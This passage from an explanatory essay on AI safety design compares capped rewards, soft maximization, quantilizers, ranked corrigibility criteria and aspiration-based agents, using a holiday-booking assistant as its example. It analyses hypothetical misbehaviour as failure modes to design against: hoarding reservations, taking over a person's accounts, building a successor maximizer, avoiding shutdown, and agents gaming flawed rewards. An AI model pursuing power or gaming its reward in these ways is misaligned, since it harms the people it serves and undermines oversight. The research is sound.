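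Thorstad also criticises the theorem about optimal policies with an example he calls Dreamland, in which an agent's single "off" state is replaced by a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can wander through the network but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that going in is optimal for most reward functions. Either agents would go in, in which case there is an easy way to make them harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. Thorstad has more sympathy with the second answer, but if it is right, counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

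A satisficer that chooses uniformly at random would almost always go into Dreamland. If it had 995 acceptable ways of counting sheep there and five acceptable outcomes elsewhere, it would count sheep 99.5% of the time. This suggests that uniform choice is a poor model of a capable assistant, which would probably group similar outcomes together.

Thorstad also argues that the theorems don't support all the conclusions people have drawn from them. An agent that avoids being switched off, or keeps its options open, doesn't necessarily want enough power to disempower humanity. He compares power to money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

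This last argument is less reassuring about an assistant on the flat part of its reward. Thorstad has other values that weigh against the robbery, but an assistant that values only min(bits, 2) has none. If the person will have at least four options either way, the assistant's objective gives it no reason to take control of their accounts and no reason not to. Thorstad's comparison therefore gives no reason to rule out a takeover, although the theorems give no reason to expect one.

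*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) partly answers Thorstad's 2024 paper. Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals with a randomly generated utility function, with no outcome favoured in advance, and assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. He finds at least "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he proves that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without some information about its goals, and in those cases the claim doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

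Turner himself has conceded that the theorem about optimal policies wrongly assumed that trained agents aim at reward, and that his paper with Tadepalli makes the same mistake to a lesser degree. He still considers the later results informative about agents that choose plans by their consequences.

Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power is a better guide to an agent's behaviour when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome can achieve its goals at least as well as one that can't. With a hard cap, though, an agent with absolute power often does no better. If the assistant can already guarantee the person 2 bits and has no other aim, absolute power would add nothing to its score. But if there is any doubt about those 2 bits and absolute power would remove it, taking power would score higher.

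## Rules for choosing among plans that leave enough options

A hard cap makes many plans tie, so a designer who uses a cap needs another rule to choose among them. The five holiday plans can be used to test such rules. Plan A saves nothing and leaves 16 places open, B saves £200 and leaves eight, C saves £500 and leaves four, D saves £900 and leaves one, and E, the careless plan, saves £200 and leaves four.

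### A small slope above the threshold

The simplest repair is to let the reward keep rising a little above the threshold:

min(bits, 2) + 0.01 × bits

If only options count, adding 0.01 for each bit gives plan A a score of 2.04, plan B 2.03, and plans C and E 2.02, so the assistant picks A. If the assistant also counts savings up to £200 and gives capped bits a weight of 3, plans B, C and E tie at 8 without the added 0.01 per bit. With it, B scores 8.03 and C and E score 8.02, so the assistant no longer picks the careless plan. A second small slope, of 0.01 for every £100 saved beyond £200, raises C to 8.05. The choice between B and C then depends on the ratio between the two slopes, so the designer is setting a weight again.

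A problem arises when extra options are free. Suppose the assistant has booked the holiday and can keep making cancellable reservations in the person's name. The person has four options now, and each reservation adds one more but slightly reduces the assistant's task reward. The table shows where the assistant stops, for the slope above and for one that follows the ceiling curve, −0.01/N.

| Cost per reservation | Options at which it stops, 0.01 × bits | Options at which it stops, −0.01/N |
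|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.00001 | 1,443 | 32 |
| Nothing | Never | Never |

The ceiling curve does much better if reservations cost even a little. If they are free, both assistants reserve every room they can find, and other travellers can't book those rooms. Reducing the slope doesn't prevent this, because any gain is greater than a cost of zero.

If the slope ends at a second threshold, say 4 bits, all plans that leave 16 or more places still tie. Reversing the slope is worse, because an assistant that lost 0.01 for each bit above 2 would close 12 of the person's 16 places just to avoid the loss. A rule that depends only on the number of options has to favour more of them, favour fewer or be indifferent, which leads to endless adding, needless destruction or a tie. To avoid all three, the rule has to take something else into account.

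The measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* never becomes flat, because one of its axioms requires total power to rise whenever any one person's power does. Its menus stay finite only because the people in the model make mistakes when they choose. This limit wouldn't apply to the reservations if the person could search them reliably.

### Soft maximization

Heitzig and Potham's assistant uses soft maximization, which draws a plan at random with

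probability of a plan ∝ 2^(β × score)

where a larger β favours the better plans more strongly. Equal scores give equal probabilities. If 100 plans leave enough options and only one of them leaves the person's situation alone, the assistant picks that one at most 1% of the time. Raising β can't change this, because it multiplies the odds of all 100 plans by the same factor.

Soft maximization removes the dependence on accidents of programming, such as whether someone typed ">" or ">=". It also spreads the risk from a mistaken score over many plans. But if one of the 100 plans does serious harm, the assistant has a 1% chance of picking it in each decision. Over 100 such decisions, the chance that it picks a harmful plan at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

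Plans that leave too few options also have some probability of being chosen, and there may be a great many of them. With β = 5 and a cap at 2 bits, a plan that leaves 2 bits is 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely as one that leaves none. If 100 plans leave 2 bits and 10,000 leave none, the assistant leaves the person without a choice 8.9% of the time. If a million plans leave none, this rises to 91%, but doubling β to 10 then lowers it to 0.9%.

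However, a designer can't simply make β very large. Heitzig and Potham chose soft maximization partly to protect against possible errors in the assistant's model, and a large β removes that protection. They also think any measure of power almost certainly leaves something out.

Soft maximization also weakens other tie-breakers. With β = 5, a slope of 0.01 per bit makes a plan that leaves a million options only 1.9 times as likely as one that leaves four. This reduces the incentive to hoard reservations, but it reduces the effect of useful preferences just as much. The assistant would pick the undisturbing plan half the time only if that plan scored 1.33 points higher than each of the other 99, which is two-thirds of the combined value of the first two bits.

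### Quantilizers

Unlike both of these rules, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer starts from what people ordinarily do. The designer supplies a trusted distribution over plans, such as how often a competent person would choose each one. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and draws a plan from that fraction. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of Taylor's work, presents this as a way to make satisficing precise.

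The exact definition, as given by Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, leads directly to a limit on harm. Let T(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. A plan above the cut-off gets Q(a) = T(a)/q. A plan below it gets zero. The plan at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than T(a)/q. So for every plan

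Q(a) ≤ T(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the harm that plan a does, where h(a) is never negative. Then

expected harm = sum of Q(a) × h(a) ≤ sum of T(a) × h(a)/q = (harm under the trusted distribution)/q

If trusted people cause a particular disaster once in 10,000 plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes it at most once in 1,000, and one with q = 0.01 at most once in 100. This limit doesn't depend on the utility function, so it holds however badly the designer wrote that function. Taylor proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee against unmeasured harms of this kind, and Carey extended the result slightly.

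An easy approximation is for the assistant to draw ten plans from the trusted distribution and carry out the best one. The assistant can choose a disastrous plan only if one is among the ten, and the chance of that is at most 10 × 1/10,000, again one in 1,000.

#### What happens to tied plans

A quantilizer doesn't remove the ties that a hard cap creates. Carey notes, following Taylor, that actions with the same utility "may be ordered arbitrarily". Suppose experienced travel agents would choose plan A 10% of the time, B 30%, C 20%, D 35% and E 5%, and the assistant values only min(bits, 2). Plans A, B, C and E tie for the top score and together make up 65% of the distribution. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps less than a sixth of this group, and the arbitrary order determines which part. If A comes first, the assistant always books nothing. If E comes first and C next, the assistant picks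 the careless plan half the time.

This has a simple remedy, which is to set q to 0.65 so that the quantilizer keeps the whole group.

| | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft maximization | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Quantilizer that keeps all tied plans | 15% | 46% | 31% | 8% |

The assistant now chooses each plan with the probability that travel agents would choose it, given that enough options remain, so the harm it does can be at most 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times theirs. The number of plans no longer matters either, because a hundred wordings of the same confirmation email split the probability of one booking between them.

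Quantilizing also limits how far the assistant pursues a reward that has no cap. The assistant can't reserve a million rooms if nobody in the trusted distribution does. It is unlikely to build a maximizer for the same reason. MIRI points out that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If people hand a job to a maximizer in one of every million plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so in at most one of every 100,000.

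#### Where the guarantee fails

A quantilizer's behavior depends heavily on its trusted distribution. A distribution learned from careless agents would make careless actions likely. A very accurate model of one person might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer nothing to rank. *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in 2024, describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something developers could build.

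The limit also weakens if the assistant quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.1, each step can become ten times as likely. A three-step disaster with a probability of one in 10,000 under the trusted distribution could then happen one time in ten, and the limit gives no protection against a four-step disaster with the same starting probability. Ranking whole plans keeps the factor at ten, but there are far more whole plans to rank than single steps.

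A quantilizer can fail in a subtler way when unmeasured benefits offset unmeasured harms across the trusted plans. Suppose nine-tenths of the plans do 1 point of good that the utility function misses, and the other tenth do 9 points of harm that it also misses. These effects cancel out on average. But if the harmful tenth have the highest utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only those plans and does 9 points of harm every time. Carey proves that when unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee, and a quantilizer with q below 1 has none.

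Carey also tested the idea in three simulated games with deliberately flawed rewards. In the first, a car earned reward for being far to the right, and an agent that maximized this reward stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In the second, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximizer fell over. In the third, a pinball player earned the usual score, and the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from recorded human attempts: 901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

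Judged by the true goal, the quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games. Compared with an agent that imitated the human players, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse with the car and in pinball, the only game for which the theory guaranteed anything. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" is therefore true of the maximizers but only partly true of imitation.

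### Ranked criteria

A designer can also rank the criteria and use each one only to break ties left by those above it. This is called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words this way, by the first letter, then the second and so on. A natural criterion for an assistant is to change as little as possible compared with some default, such as doing nothing.

The result depends heavily on the order. In the holiday example, let the change be the number of places a plan closes, which is 0 for plan A, 8 for B, 12 for C and E, and 15 for D.

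| Order of criteria | Plan |
|---|---|
| Enough options, then least change, then savings | A |
| Enough options, then savings, then least change | C |
| Enough options, then savings of at least £200, then least change | B |

If the assistant ranks least change above savings, it never books anything, because booking always changes something. Ranking savings above least change gets the holiday booked, but the assistant still closes 12 places to save a penny. Only the last order gets the holiday booked and keeps some surplus options, which it does by also putting a threshold on the task.

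The least-change criterion is valuable because it gives the assistant a reason to leave alone whatever it doesn't need. Destroying 1,020 of a person's 1,024 options, taking control of their bank accounts, and releasing a successor into the world are all large changes.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, develops a ranked design for corrigibility, which means that people can correct an AI or shut it down without resistance. The assistant has five separate scores. From most to least important, they reward it for:

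1. waiting for a person's decision
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. having little impact
5. doing its task, with a limit on how much the task can earn

The impact score uses a list of auxiliary goals. For each goal, the assistant estimates how favorable the world would be to that goal after its move and after no move. The penalty is the average size of the difference between the two estimates, so improvements count as impact just as losses do.

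Nayebi adds the five scores up with weights α1 to α5 that leave wide gaps between them. If the task reward lies between −B and B, the condition on the last two weights is

α4 > (2B/|c_min|) × α5

Here c_min is a number between −1 and 0. The condition ensures that an impact penalty of size |c_min| outweighs the largest possible difference in task reward, 2B. With B = 1 and |c_min| = 0.1, the weight on low impact must be more than 20 times the weight on the task. At 25 times, an impact of 0.1 subtracts 2.5 points, which is more than any difference in task reward can offset. An impact of 0.01 subtracts only 0.25 points, which the task can outweigh, so low impact strictly outranks the task only for changes above a certain size. The weight that always protects a threshold of options has the same structure.

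In Nayebi's one-round game, an assistant that ranks low impact above its task can still complete the task, because it can propose an action and wait. Waiting changes nothing, so it carries no penalty, and the assistant acts if the person approves. Nayebi proves that under the best policy the assistant always waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth, and pursues the task subject to these requirements. If a holiday assistant applied the penalty to the booking itself, with nobody to approve it, it would fall in the top row of the table and choose to stay at home.

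A person can approve a plan that doesn't benefit them. Nayebi shows that an assistant can meet the conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average. To rule this out, he has to assume that the person refuses whenever refusing is better, and that switching the assistant off does no harm on average.

As with strict priority for options, a tiny difference or error in a high criterion overrides everything below it. Treating nearly equal scores as ties can prevent this. When each holiday place has a 10% chance of being fully booked, plan A scores very slightly more than plan B's 1.9998 bits. If the assistant treats scores within 0.01 of each other as equal, A and B tie, and it rules out plans C and E, which score 1.82. It then chooses B over A for its greater savings. The designer has to choose the tolerance, and the assistant still rejects a plan just outside it, however well that plan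 does on the lower criteria.

Because Nayebi's design is a weighted sum, he can put an upper limit on the probability that errors lead to failures. The probability that the assistant acts without waiting, lies or has an impact is at most C × ε, where ε is the planning error plus four times the error in the learned scores, and C is smaller if the gaps between the weights are wider. If C is 1.5 and both errors are 0.01 points, the limit is 1.5 × 0.05 = 7.5%. Wider gaps help less than the drop in C alone would, because large weights also multiply any error in the scores they apply to.

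One problem with the least-change rule is that the designer has to choose the default and what counts as change. For example, if the person's refundable fare expires tonight, doing nothing changes their options but not the assistant's behaviour. Another problem is that an assistant that minimizes change is still optimizing, so it might work hard to cancel side effects that nobody minds.

### Aiming at a target

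The rules so far start from a score where higher is better. Dima and colleagues describe agents that instead aim for an acceptable average, which the researchers call an aspiration. The work is part of the SatisfIA project, in which Jobst Heitzig leads a group of volunteers.

An agent can hit an average by tossing a coin between two extreme plans. The project's algorithm tries to use less extreme actions. For a single quantity and a single target value, it works as follows:

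1. For every situation, the agent works out the lowest and highest averages it could still achieve from there.
2. It picks a candidate action by whatever safety rule the designer likes. If that action can't achieve the target, it mixes in another action from the other side of the target, and gives the candidate as much probability as the target allows.
3. Once it sees what has happened, it sets a new target at the same relative height within the range it can now achieve.

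Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a good situation, where the assistant can leave the person 2 to 6 bits, or a bad one, where it can leave 0 to 2. On average, the assistant can then leave 1 to 4 bits. A target of 3 is two-thirds of the way up this range, so in each situation the assistant aims two-thirds of the way up that situation's range, which is 4.67 bits in the good one and 1.33 in the bad one. The two average to the target of 3. If the only actions available in the good situation leave 4 or 6 bits, the assistant chooses the 6-bit action with probability 1/3.

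Half the time the person ends up with only 1.33 bits, which is again a reason to cap each outcome before averaging.

The method can handle several quantities at once. In an example from the paper, a shopper has to buy ten oranges or apples in any combination, at no more than €1 each. A holiday assistant could similarly have to save between £200 and £500 and leave between 2 and 4 bits on average. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any aspiration achievable at the start. Their proof requires a correct model of a finite world in which no situation recurs. The work needed to prepare a plan grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations, but that number is enormous in a realistic world. In spring 2024 the project still consisted of theory, prototype software and simulations in simple environments.

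Many policies usually meet the same aspiration. The project's researchers see this as an advantage because the designer can choose among those policies using safety criteria, such as avoiding extreme actions. If the designer supplies no criterion, the algorithm allows an arbitrary choice.

An exact target also makes the assistant remove surplus options. If the person has 1,024 options and the target is 3 bits, the assistant must remove all but about eight, as it would with a reversed slope. A range with no upper bound, such as "3 bits or more", avoids this but lets the assistant add options without limit if its other criteria favor doing so. The same choice arises in setting the upper bound of Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer.

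#### When the target is out of reach

A target can also be too high. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied this with a different kind of agent, which learns by trial and error which of several actions pays off. It values each action at

(share of trials spent on it) × (average reward − aspiration level)

and always takes the action with the highest value. If an action beats the aspiration level, trying it more often makes its value higher, so the agent settles on it. If every action falls short, all the values are negative, and trying an action more often makes its value lower. The agent then keeps going back to actions it has neglected.

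Consider an agent choosing between two actions that succeed 80% and 20% of the time. With an aspiration of 0.6, the agent soon sticks to the better one. With an aspiration of 1, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.8, and the values balance when the agent spends 80% of its trials on the better action and 20% on the worse, so it keeps returning to the worse action indefinitely.

Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight actions whose success rates were drawn at random. With the aspiration set to 1, exploration never settled, and the total loss compared with always taking the best action kept growing at a constant rate. A version that lowered its aspiration as evidence came in lost much less, though the researchers point out that their earlier proof of a finite loss doesn't cover it.

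This result matters for an assistant that has to discover what it can do for a person, though it doesn't apply directly to the SatisfIA algorithm, which checks what is achievable before it starts. If the threshold is 5 bits and nothing can give the person more than 3, an assistant that doesn't know this might keep rearranging their life to find the other 2. A maximizer with a hard cap at 5 bits has a related problem, because it would never reach the cap and so would behave as if it had none.

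### How the rules compare

| Rule added to a hard cap | Does any tie remain? | Does unlimited pursuit return? |
|---|---|---|
| Small slope | Only between plans that leave equally many options | Yes, if extra options are free |
| Soft maximization | Yes, and chance settles it | No |
| Quantilizer | Yes, and people's habits set the odds | No, because it only picks plans that trusted people might pick |
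| Enough options, enough task reward, then least change | Only between plans that change equally much | Not of options, but possibly of ever smaller changes |
| Aspiration with an upper limit | Yes, and the designer's safety criteria settle it | Not of the targeted quantity |

Ranked criteria come closest to passing both tests, but only quantilizers have a guarantee that holds even when the objective is badly written. An assistant would lose this guarantee if it combined the two by using a quantilizer to select the best tenth of the trusted plans and then taking the one that changes least. It would then take the same plan every time. If trusted people chose that plan only once in 10,000 times, any harm specific to it would become 10,000 times as likely, instead of ten times.

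The designer can avoid this by making least change part of the ranking. The assistant ranks the trusted plans by whether they leave enough options, then by whether they do enough of the task, then by how little they change, and draws at random from the top tenth. It will sometimes pick a plan that changes more than necessary, but the limit of ten times the usual harm still holds.
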